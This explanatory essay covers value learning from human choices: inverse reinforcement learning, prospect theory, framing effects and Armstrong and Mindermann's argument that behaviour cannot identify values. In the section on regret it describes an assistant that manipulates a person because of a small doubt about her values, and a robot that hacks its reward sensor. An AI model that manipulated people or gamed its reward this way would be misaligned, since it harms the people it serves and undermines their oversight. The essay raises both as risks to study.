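# Inferring values from biased choices: why loss aversion, framing, status quo bias and anchoring leave a person's values undetermined

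## Learning values from choices, and four effects that shift choices

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from what they choose. Economists have long done this with purchases and bets. AI developers now do it too. They collect human choices, fit a numerical description of what people value, and train a system to act on it. But a choice depends both on a person's values and on how they get from those values to an action, and people make systematic errors in the second step. Four of the best-known errors are loss aversion (losses weigh more than equal gains), framing (the wording of the options changes which one people choose), status quo bias (people stay with what they already have) and anchoring (people's judgments shift towards an irrelevant number).

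A woman turns down a coin toss that would pay her $150 on heads and cost her $100 on tails, even though the toss is worth $25 on average. Perhaps losing a dollar matters more to her than gaining $1.50. Or perhaps she cares equally about dollars won and lost but misjudges the bet, acting as though tails had a better than 60 per cent chance of coming up. Both explanations fit her refusal, but a good adviser managing her money would turn down such bets in the first case and accept them in the second.

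### From choices to a reward function

The numerical description is a *reward function*, which scores each outcome or action by how much the person values it. Programmers can write one by hand, but it can reward behaviour they didn't intend. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a trained agent never finished the course because it earned a high score by crashing round in circles.

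Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. The inputs are the possible states of an environment, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the person's observed behaviour. The algorithm then searches for a reward function under which that behaviour scores better than the alternatives. The earliest algorithms, which Ng and Russell published in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, chose the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat other behaviour by the widest margin.

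Copying a person's choices is simpler than inferring her values, but a copy can't outperform the person and may be useless in a setting she never faced. For example, a record of a driver's turns in one city isn't enough to plan her route in another, but we can plan it if we know she wants to get home quickly and safely.

People also slip, so the learner needs a rule that leaves room for error. The usual one is the *Boltzmann model*, on which people choose better options more often and make random errors whose size depends on a parameter β:

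P(a) = e^(β·V(a)) / Σ e^(β·V(a′))

V(a) is the value of option a under the reward function, and the sum runs over every option on offer. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, she gets closer to always taking the best option.

Often nobody demonstrates anything, and the learner simply shows a person two options and asks which is better. With two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use to teach a simulated robot how to move among pedestrians:

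P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

If option A has value 2, option B has value 1, and β is 1, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. With β at 3, the probability rises to 95 per cent. A learner runs this calculation backwards. If someone picks A in 73 comparisons out of 100, it infers that β times the difference in value is about 1.

The errors in this model are random, so they average out as data accumulate, but the effect of a steady bias remains. If the woman refuses her coin toss nine times in ten, a Boltzmann learner infers that she values the bet well below declining it, and more refusals at the same rate strengthen that inference. The inference is right if she minds losses and wrong if she is mistaken about the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues in which systematic mistakes of this sort led learners that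 allowed only for noise to make wrong inferences.

### Two senses of identification

A quantity is *identifiable* if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data would leave only one value that fits. In the comparison above, the learner can identify the product of β and the value difference, but not β alone. A difference of 1 with β = 1 and a difference of 0.5 with β = 2 both give a choice probability of 73 per cent, so further comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish them.

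Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the person's ranking of the options, and the ranking is what an assistant needs to choose for her. Observing her in more varied situations can remove other ambiguity. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or may like motorways, and if the motorway closes for a week, her detour will help to show which. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human error creates a worse problem, because observing the person in more settings might not remove it.

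In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a person's *policy* is the complete rule for what she would do in every situation, including every way a choice could be presented to her. Her *planner* is whatever turns her reward function into that policy, with all her skill, haste and bias. A *decomposition* is a pair of planner and reward function that together produce the policy. They assume that the learner knows the policy perfectly, which no real learner does. It can therefore predict every choice the person will make, and watching her longer would teach it nothing more. It still has to find the decomposition, and their theorem shows that the policy does not determine a unique one, even for a learner that favours simple explanations.

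Learning what someone wants therefore involves two tasks. *Identifying the choice model* means recovering the parameters that predict what a person will choose. *Identifying the values* means determining which of those parameters belong to the reward function and which to the planner.

The coin toss needs both. More bets can improve the choice model. The woman's answers to gambles in which she can only win reveal how she treats probabilities when she can't lose, and her answers to gambles that mix wins with losses begin to reveal the extra weight she puts on losing. Suppose the results clearly show that she treats the odds about correctly but weighs a lost dollar like two gained ones. We now have a good choice model, but her values are as undetermined as before, because the double weight might express how bad losing money is for her, or it might be a reflex she would be glad to lose. Her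 choices are the same either way, so to go further someone has to supply a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake that observed behaviour cannot supply.

It is easy to confuse the two jobs because a successful prediction looks like understanding. A learner that predicts 99 refusals out of 100 has learned a great deal about the woman but may still give her bad advice.

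### Prospect theory

Prospect theory gives a precise mathematical model of loss aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into cumulative prospect theory, whose equations many researchers still use. In the rival expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In cumulative prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a *reference point*, usually where they stand now, instead of valuing their final wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight that differs from the probability.

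The value function has two branches:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^η, if x is a loss

Here x is the distance from the reference point. Exponents below 1 make the curve flatten out, so that going from $0 to $100 counts for more than going from $1,000 to $1,100. The *loss-aversion coefficient* λ is how many times more a loss weighs in choice than a gain of the same size. (Tversky and Kahneman write β for the second exponent; η, which Tung and colleagues use, avoids confusion with the β of the Boltzmann model.)

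The weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

and the one for losses, w⁻, has the same shape with δ in place of γ. When a gamble has several outcomes the weights work cumulatively. The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. Losses work the same way from the bottom up, with "at least that badly" and "strictly worse". The value of the whole gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

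Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for each person in their experiment and reported these medians:

| Parameter | What it governs | Median (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| α, η | how fast gains and losses flatten out | 0.88 for both |
| λ | extra weight on losses | 2.25 |
| γ | distortion of probabilities of gains | 0.61 |
| δ | distortion of probabilities of losses | 0.69 |

At these values, a 1 per cent chance of a gain carries a weight of about 0.055, more than five times its actual probability, while a 99 per cent chance carries only about 0.91. An even chance carries about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. For the woman's coin toss, the $150 gain has a value of about 82 and the $100 loss a value of about −129. The weighted sum is about −24, so she refuses. If λ is set to 1 and nothing else changes, the sum rises to about +8, so loss aversion is the reason a person with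 these parameters turns the bet down.

The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer series then narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. The median value the students placed on a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 was $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and the median for an even chance was $36. With losses, the students tended to do the reverse, gambling when a large loss was likely and paying for safety when it was unlikely. The full pattern, across gains and losses, appeared in 22 of the 25 students. The money in the gambles was hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Camerer in which several hundred people gave much the same answers whether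 or not the money was real.

Loss aversion shows up in a separate set of problems. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202. The required win was $61 for a $25 loss and $280 for a $150 loss. A further comparison shows that the reference point is behind this. When a possible loss grew from $20 to $50, students wanted the possible win to grow by $62, about two dollars for each dollar of extra loss. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything, and students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 drop in the worse outcome. A theory without a reference point cannot easily explain why the added $70 should halve the compensation students wanted.

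Yet the equations do not determine where the reference point lies. Tversky and Kahneman split a decision into a framing phase, in which the person works out what counts as a gain or a loss, and a valuation phase, in which the equations apply. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of the framing phase, so an outside observer has to guess the reference point or estimate it along with everything else.

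The decimals in the table also suggest more precision than the data support. With the median parameters, the formula gives a prize of about $274 to balance an even chance of losing $100, well above the $202 the students asked for. To get $202, λ would have to be about 1.7 if the other medians are kept, or 2.02 if values are straight-line and probabilities undistorted. The same answer thus fits rather different coefficients, depending on what else the analyst assumes.

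A learner that ignores these effects is *misspecified*, meaning that the model of human choice it assumes doesn't match how people choose. Tung and colleagues tested a case in simulation. Their robot had seven possible moves. For each move in each scene, they simulated 50 futures and scored each one on five features, such as clearance from pedestrians, progress towards the goal and number of collisions. Simulated users with known reward weights then compared the moves. Some users followed expected utility theory, and others followed prospect theory, with either the 1992 parameter values or a more extreme set that had λ = 3. When a prospect-theory user supplied the comparisons, a learner that assumed expected utility settled at higher regret (a measure of how much worse its chosen moves were), while a learner that estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the reward weights kept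 improving as it received more comparisons. With expected-utility users the result reversed, because the extra parameters only made learning less efficient.

Tung and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the simpler learner could represent the users' fear of rare collisions only in the reward function. This is plausible and a useful warning. But the experiment involved no human beings, and the researchers could separate values from risk attitudes only because they had written both into the users beforehand. They had decided that λ and the probability weights were part of the planner, which is what is in dispute in the case of the woman and her coin toss.

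### Frames, defaults and anchors

A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what people choose but is assumed not to change what they prefer. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and picked one of two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

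| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% (Program A) | 28% (Program B) |
| Deaths | 22% (Program C) | 78% (Program D) |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so Programs A and C have the same result, as do Programs B and D. Changing the wording reduced the share of people who chose the certain option from a large majority to a small minority.

Prospect theory explains the reversal through the reference point and the curvature of the value function. "Saved" leads the reader to count from a baseline on which everybody dies, and "die" from one on which everybody lives. With undistorted probabilities and the exponent of 0.88 from the money experiments, used here only as an illustration, saving 200 people for certain scores about 106, against 93 for the gamble. Counted as deaths, the certain loss of 400 scores −195 and the gamble −186, before applying the loss-aversion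 coefficient λ. Since λ multiplies both scores, it cannot affect which is larger. Loss aversion therefore does not drive this reversal, although people often mention the two effects together.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first group in the table ranks the certain programme clearly ahead, while one fitted to the second group ranks the gamble clearly ahead. When all 307 answers are pooled, about 47 per cent favour certainty, so the students look close to indifferent even though each group had a clear preference. A learner that never sees the wording cannot tell that the pooled answers combine two opposite preferences.

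Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is the current or default one than when there is no default. An employee who stays in the pension plan her firm enrolled her in may like the plan, may find switching a nuisance, or may never have opened the letter about her enrollment.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they considered earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. Someone who has just considered whether a bottle of wine is worth $90 will tend to name a higher price for it than someone who has just considered $10. It is therefore unclear whether either of them had a price in mind beforehand.

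### How well the effects hold up

Many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate, but prospect theory has held up better than most. Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currency amounts. Pooled across countries, 94 per cent of the questions gave the original result, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions on which the theory's main claims rest. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices in those comparisons, and nearly half of the choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory.

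However, 77 per cent of the effects across countries and questions were smaller than in 1979. The framing comparison held in every country, but the reflection effect, the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses, was less consistent and appeared in 73 per cent of the tests. The disease problem involves the same switch, so this result is relevant to it, although Ruggeri et al. asked about money and did not rerun the disease problem.

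Most of this evidence concerns populations, but an assistant that learns one woman's values needs to know how she chooses. Ruggeri et al. compare their results with a study by Millroth and colleagues, who counted how many of the theory's signature departures from expected utility each individual showed. The most common number was two in that study and five in Ruggeri et al.'s own sample, still well below the number for someone who always behaves as the theory describes. A learner that assumes everyone has the average bias will therefore be wrong about many individuals, and it may correct for errors they do not make.

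The 1979 questions do not measure λ. The largest survey of estimates, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The same team's earlier working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reports that about 94 per cent of the estimates are above 1, the point at which losses and gains weigh the same. It puts the median at only 1.69, because a tail of very large estimates raises the mean. It also reports that estimates from unpublished papers are about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, which may reflect selective publication, though the difference is not statistically significant. The study design features that the team recorded explain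 only 14 per cent of the variation between estimates.

Walasek and colleagues got a much lower figure in 2018. They fitted the same model to the raw data behind 19 published estimates and found an average λ of 1.31. Only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion. Walasek and colleagues included far fewer studies than Brown and colleagues did, and they re-estimated λ where Brown and colleagues used the reported numbers, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap. It is reasonable to accept that people, on average, weigh losses more heavily than gains in risky choices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

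Part of the looseness is mathematical. Brown and colleagues point out that λ cancels out of any comparison between gambles that contain only losses, so only gambles that mix gains with losses can identify it. They also note that λ depends on the units of measurement when the exponents for gains and losses differ. For example, if α = 0.8, η = 0.9 and λ = 2 for amounts in dollars, the same preferences expressed in cents give a λ of 2 × 100^(−0.1), or about 1.26. In such cases, λ can't be interpreted as a measure of how much a person minds losing without knowing the units.

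Even so, researchers still use the 1992 figure. Brown and colleagues, whose own interval for λ lies below 2.25, list several finance papers that use λ = 2.25 in their simulations. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives the full 1992 set of parameters as typical values for modelling people who compete with AI agents. Tung and colleagues use the set for one of their two groups of prospect-theory users, but with a different weighting curve from the one it was estimated for. The set is serviceable as a stand-in for a generic human, but its values are medians from 25 students.

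The sharpest dissent comes from David Gal and Derek Rucker, two marketing scholars, who argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that the research does not support a general rule that losses outweigh gains. In their view, whether losses outweigh gains depends on the circumstances. Much of their criticism concerns choices that involve no gambling, such as when people demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. They say inertia would also produce that gap, since keeping the mug and keeping the money are both ways of doing nothing.

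The meta-analysis does not answer Gal and Rucker on this point. Brown and colleagues excluded studies of buying and selling prices because most had not set out to estimate λ. Ruggeri et al. likewise say that their data cannot show whether status quo bias or loss aversion is the better explanation where the two compete. A learner built to assume loss aversion will infer a large λ when it observes someone refusing to sell a mug. If Gal and Rucker are right about that person, the learner will have misdescribed how she chooses even before it tries to infer what she values.

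## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from biases

Suppose a learner knows where one woman's reference point lies and how heavily she weighs losses, and correctly predicts whether she will sell the mug, take the coin toss or switch pension plans. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner still can't tell what she values. Their argument has three premises: observation can reveal at most her policy, every reward function fits that policy when combined with some planner, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the split into planner and reward function that a reasonable observer would choose. The claim about reward functions is a theorem with a very short proof. The claim about simplicity is partly a theorem and partly a conjecture, and it is the premise most open to dispute.

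### What perfect observation supplies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the same problem in a 2015 post. He imagines giving a learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because he has removed every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open.

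The lookup table covers what the woman would say as well as what she would do. It includes her answer to "Do you regret turning down that bet?" and her answer to the same question after a course in probability. Asking her therefore doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are more behaviour, and a learner can use them only if it assumes something about how they relate to what she wants. The table leaves out whatever goes on inside her head. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an agent's internal workings might reveal preferences that its actions don't, and they give two poker-playing algorithms as an example, so their premise is limited to behavioural evidence.

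An assistant that copies a person's choices can't outperform her, so one that is meant to improve on them has to disregard some of her behaviour as mistaken. The model of her errors determines which behaviour it disregards, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". The usual methods of machine learning can't supply it, because they select models by how well they predict, and two models of her errors can predict equally well while differing on which behaviour is mistaken.

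Christiano doesn't think this matters everywhere. In a narrow domain people may be close to rational, in which case a simple model with random errors is good enough. He gives the example of driving from one place to another, and later evidence supports him. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the project's measure of quality. Christiano expects trouble in tasks such as designing a city, running a company and setting policy, where nobody would want a machine to repeat human mistakes more efficiently.

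### Every reward function fits

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a decomposition of the policy π is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. The reward function R assigns a score between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and the planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They also prove that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

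A planner is a rule that turns every possible reward function into a policy. A woman with the planner in the proof would make the same choices whether she loved money, hated it or cared only about birds. Her behaviour can't rule out this planner, even though it seems contrived, because the learner sees her planner's output for only one reward function, the one she actually has, and doesn't know which one that is. To learn how she pursues values in general, the learner would have to watch her pursue different values.

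Putting probabilities on the possibilities doesn't help unless they already contain the answer. The probability of the observed policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) is how likely each planner was before the learner saw anything, and the policy can't supply it. Take a person with two decisions to make and two options in each, so that four policies are possible. If every planner is equally likely (with scores in finitely many steps, so that we can count the planners), each of the four policies has a probability of one quarter under every reward function. Observing the policy then teaches the learner nothing about the reward.

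Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions forever, yet an AI that maximises one may do something terrible by the standards of the other. Experiments can't always tell scientific theories apart either. In a blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, but it doesn't matter much which one we use, because we would build the same satellites either way.

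A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. He may want the coffee, or he may wish he could wake up without it, and most of us would accept either account. The commenter's other example is someone who has never tried heroin. If he tried it, he would behave as though he wanted it, so an AI could conclude that he wants heroin and that his abstinence is a mistake. This conclusion has the same structure as the claim that the coffee drinker would rather do without coffee, and it can fit the behaviour just as well.

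Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's observation that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further assumption. The comparison is useful but limited, because they are asking what the woman values, not what she ought to value. Even answering that question requires a judgment about which of her actions were mistakes.

### Five decompositions of two choices

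A small example shows how to build the strange decompositions. The woman gets two offers. The first is the earlier coin toss, which pays $150 on heads and costs her $100 on tails. The second is a free ticket for the same toss, which also pays $150 on heads but costs her nothing on tails. She declines the toss and accepts the ticket. Neither decision affects the other, so her policy consists of these two choices.

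A reasonable observer might think that she values money but flinches whenever she could lose some. Measured in hundreds of dollars, accepting the toss is worth 0.25 on average and accepting the ticket is worth 0.75, while declining either is worth 0. Her planner takes the option with the higher score unless it involves a possible loss. (Another observer might put the flinch in the reward function, but one reasonable decomposition is enough here.)

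The *indifferent* decomposition sets all the scores to 0 and uses a planner that follows a list of her two choices whatever the scores are. On this account, she wants nothing and acts by rote.

In the *greedy* decomposition, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate score. We give a score of 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other action. Under this decomposition, she wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.

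We can then reverse both parts. If the planner picks the lowest score, and each action she takes scores −1, she makes the same choices again, although now she is always doing what she least wants. This *anti-greedy* decomposition is one case of a move that works on any decomposition. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that changes the sign of every score and then does what p would do:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

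It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If we negate both parts of the reasonable decomposition, the result describes a woman who wants to lose her money and is systematically wrong about how to do it.

| Decomposition | Toss: accept, decline | Ticket: accept, decline | Planner | What an assistant maximising the reward would advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0 | picks the higher score unless she could lose money | accept both |
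| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | follows the list, whatever the scores | no preference |
| Greedy | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | picks the higher score | decline the toss, accept the ticket |
| Anti-greedy | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | picks the lower score | accept the toss, decline the ticket |
| Reversed | −0.25, 0 | −0.75, 0 | changes every sign, then acts as in the reasonable decomposition | decline both |

Every row of the table predicts her behaviour perfectly. Advice on two yes-or-no decisions can take only four forms, and the table contains all four.

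### How bad the advice can be

*Regret* is the difference between the score an assistant achieves and the best score it could have achieved under the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers agents that observe a faulty version of the true reward. For instance, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is genuine and the one it gets for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could produce. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the fault with the person's planner, because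 it also comes between the true reward and what the learner sees.

The proof matches each reward function with its mirror image. Under some reward function R, let M be the best total score that any plan could achieve and m the worst, and let G be the score of the assistant's own plan. Its regret is M − G. Under −R its score is −G, while the best possible score is now −m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Now choose the R with the widest gap between best and worst. Since Theorem 1 leaves both R and −R in play, the assistant can't exclude the one that hurts. (The scores in Everitt and colleagues' version run from 0 to 1, so their mirror image is 1 − R, but the argument is the same.)

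In the example with two offers, the gap is widest when one action in each decision scores 1 and the other scores −1. The best total is then 2 and the worst is −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. Any plan risks a regret of at least 2. An assistant that decides both offers by flipping a coin has an expected regret of at most 2, so by this standard no plan beats acting at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar case with two states. Each candidate reward function gives reward in only one of them, and an agent that doesn't know which state is rewarded can do no better than alternate between the two, losing half of the attainable value.

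The bound describes the worst case over every conceivable reward function, including ones nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't show that a large regret is likely. Everitt and colleagues say their result isn't surprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft wrote that this part was hardly new and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead. I think the reviewer was right that simplicity is the more interesting part, because a bound for a learner with no assumptions is mainly a reason to look for some.

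A more practical worry is that an assistant can influence the people it learns from. A system that shows someone a manipulative advert and sees her buy the product may conclude that she wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small doubt about her values could make manipulation attractive. Suppose an assistant assigns a 99 per cent probability to her ordinary reward function and 1 per cent to a twisted version. The two agree until someone manipulates her, after which the twisted version assigns the maximum reward to whatever she has been manipulated into doing. In invented numbers, leaving her alone is worth 0.60 on both versions, while a certain manipulation is worth 0.599 on the ordinary version and 1 on the twisted one, for an expected value of about 0.603. The assistant therefore manipulates her, even though it assigns a 99 per cent probability to this making her slightly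 worse off.

### Two milder kinds of ambiguity

Researchers knew before 2018 that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, but they had largely stopped worrying about it. Amin and Singh (2016) explain why in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One kind of ambiguity is harmless, and further experiments can remove the other.

The harmless kind of ambiguity comes from the choice of units, as when we double every score. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the constant reward function in it. An agent with a constant reward function values everything equally and may do anything, so no experiment can rule that function out. They therefore don't require an algorithm to identify the agent's reward function in that case.

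The fixable kind of unidentifiability, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, comes from observing the agent in too few environments, as with the commuter who may like speed or may like motorways. Each environment in which the agent behaves optimally rules out the reward functions under which some other behaviour would have been better, leaving only those that fit every experiment so far. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, a small number of experiments narrows these to a single reward function, apart from the choice of units.

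Rawat and Rust, surveying the field in August 2026, cite a later and stronger result by Cao and colleagues, who prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. They also show that a single environment establishes little without further restrictions. If we score each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the resulting reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, and the behaviour counts as optimal for it. This is closely related to the greedy decomposition in the table. But in a second environment, where actions have different consequences, that reward function can predict different behaviour from the true one, and observing the person there can reveal the difference.

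A second environment doesn't rule out the strange decompositions of the woman's choices, because all of these results assume a known planner. In them, the agent is optimal, or nearly optimal with random errors of a known form, and only the reward function is unknown. A new environment can then tell us more about the reward function, because we already know how the agent turns rewards into choices. If we don't know the planner, a new environment gives us another observation, but we also have to explain how the planner behaves there.

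Suppose the woman gets a third offer, a free raffle ticket, and accepts it. To fit this choice, the indifferent decomposition needs another line in the list, and the greedy one needs another score of 1. A critic could fairly object that these two only record her choices and don't predict them. But the reversed decomposition predicts that she will take the ticket, with nothing added. It computes the same policy as the reasonable decomposition, so the two give the same prediction for every offer she ever gets.

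Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two. It comes from not knowing how irrational the person is, and they say more observation can't necessarily resolve it. But if we can assume something about the planner, for example that it is the same in every environment and has only a few adjustable parameters, observing the person in new environments becomes informative again.

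Economists and transport researchers reach a similar conclusion from practical experience. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy but differ in what they attribute to the reward and what to hidden constraints. For example, if a model omits the fact that a traveller has no car, it may attribute her bus trips to a strong preference for buses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that a reward function learned from people's preferences doesn't measure how well off they are unless there is a separate reason to interpret it that way.

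### Why simplicity does not help

One objection is that four of the five rows in the table are implausible. Scientists often reject implausible theories, usually because a simpler one fits equally well. "She likes money and is averse to losses" seems a simple account, while a list of everything she would do in every situation would be extremely long.

Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The objection fails on this measure, because the indifferent decomposition can use the shortest program that generates her policy instead of the list.

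Applying any decomposition's planner to its reward function gives her policy and takes only one short instruction, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build all three decompositions from the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent one adds a few characters that make the planner ignore the scores and run that program. The greedy one uses a reward function that runs the program and gives a score of 1 if the action matches its output. The anti-greedy one also needs a couple of minus signs. All three are therefore within a small constant of the lowest complexity any decomposition could have.

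The reversed decomposition is harder to dismiss. Changing two signs converts the reasonable decomposition into the reversed one and vice versa, so the two are nearly equally complex. A learner that looks for the simplest account of the woman's behaviour therefore has essentially no grounds for deciding whether she wants money or wants to be rid of it.

The remaining claim is that the reasonable decomposition is *more* complex than the silly ones, so a learner looking for simplicity would actively avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable decomposition contains information about mistakes. In the example, it implies that the woman gave up 0.25 by declining the toss and nothing by accepting the ticket. The indifferent and greedy decompositions imply that she never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy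 one implies that she makes a mistake of size 1 every time. Over a lifetime of choices, the reasonable decomposition must specify how large her error is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number sways her more over chocolate than over wine, while each of the others needs only a single constant.

They also argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because competent judges who see the same behaviour disagree about it. They cite a 1984 study in which Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. A decomposition that settles such cases partly reflects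 the judgement of whoever made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one, which is some evidence that none exists.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

The length of a program depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable decomposition and every other decomposition takes pages, and there the razor would work perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as ignoring an input or changing a sign take little code, but they admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. The reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity also pointed out that their draft put no upper limit on the constant involved. If the constant is large, "among the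 simplest" covers so many decompositions that it means little. This is a fair criticism of the precise statements, but it does less damage to the argument about the reversed decomposition, since a language in which a minus sign takes a lot of code would be very odd.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The same reviewer called its central assumption strong and unjustified, but later raised the paper's score because of the authors' explanation. Another reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any human subjects. The logic also has a gap, because showing that the reasonable decomposition is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is extremely complex too. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman would do first calculates what she wants and then applies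 her habits and errors. In that case the reasonable decomposition would be about as simple as any could be, and the silly ones, which have to contain a program for her policy, would be slightly longer.

I don't think preferring the simplest explanation solves the learner's problem, though nobody has ruled it out. The idea has some appeal because the same style of argument seems to threaten physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law stating that whatever happened had to happen, yet preferring simplicity appears to work well for physicists. But the reasonable decomposition would be only a few characters of code shorter than its rivals, and its opposite would be only two minus signs longer. That margin is too small to rely on when someone's life savings are at stake. It is also far from obvious that the shortest program for a human being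 would divide neatly into wants and errors. Christiano expects that if cognitive science has an answer, it is more likely to be that the question wasn't well defined.

Another response is to rule out the silly decompositions, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways of doing this in an appendix. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't work, because the indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't work either, because a planner that picks the option with the highest score is about as simple as a planner can be. Penalising slow programs also fails to exclude the indifferent decomposition, which takes no longer to run than the policy does.

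A cleverer proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three, but not mixtures of them. In the example, the woman could decline the toss by rote, where both options score 0, and accept the ticket because accepting it scores 1. With more situations, we can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most of the proposals they have heard come from a desire to escape the theorem rather than from a principled understanding of planners.

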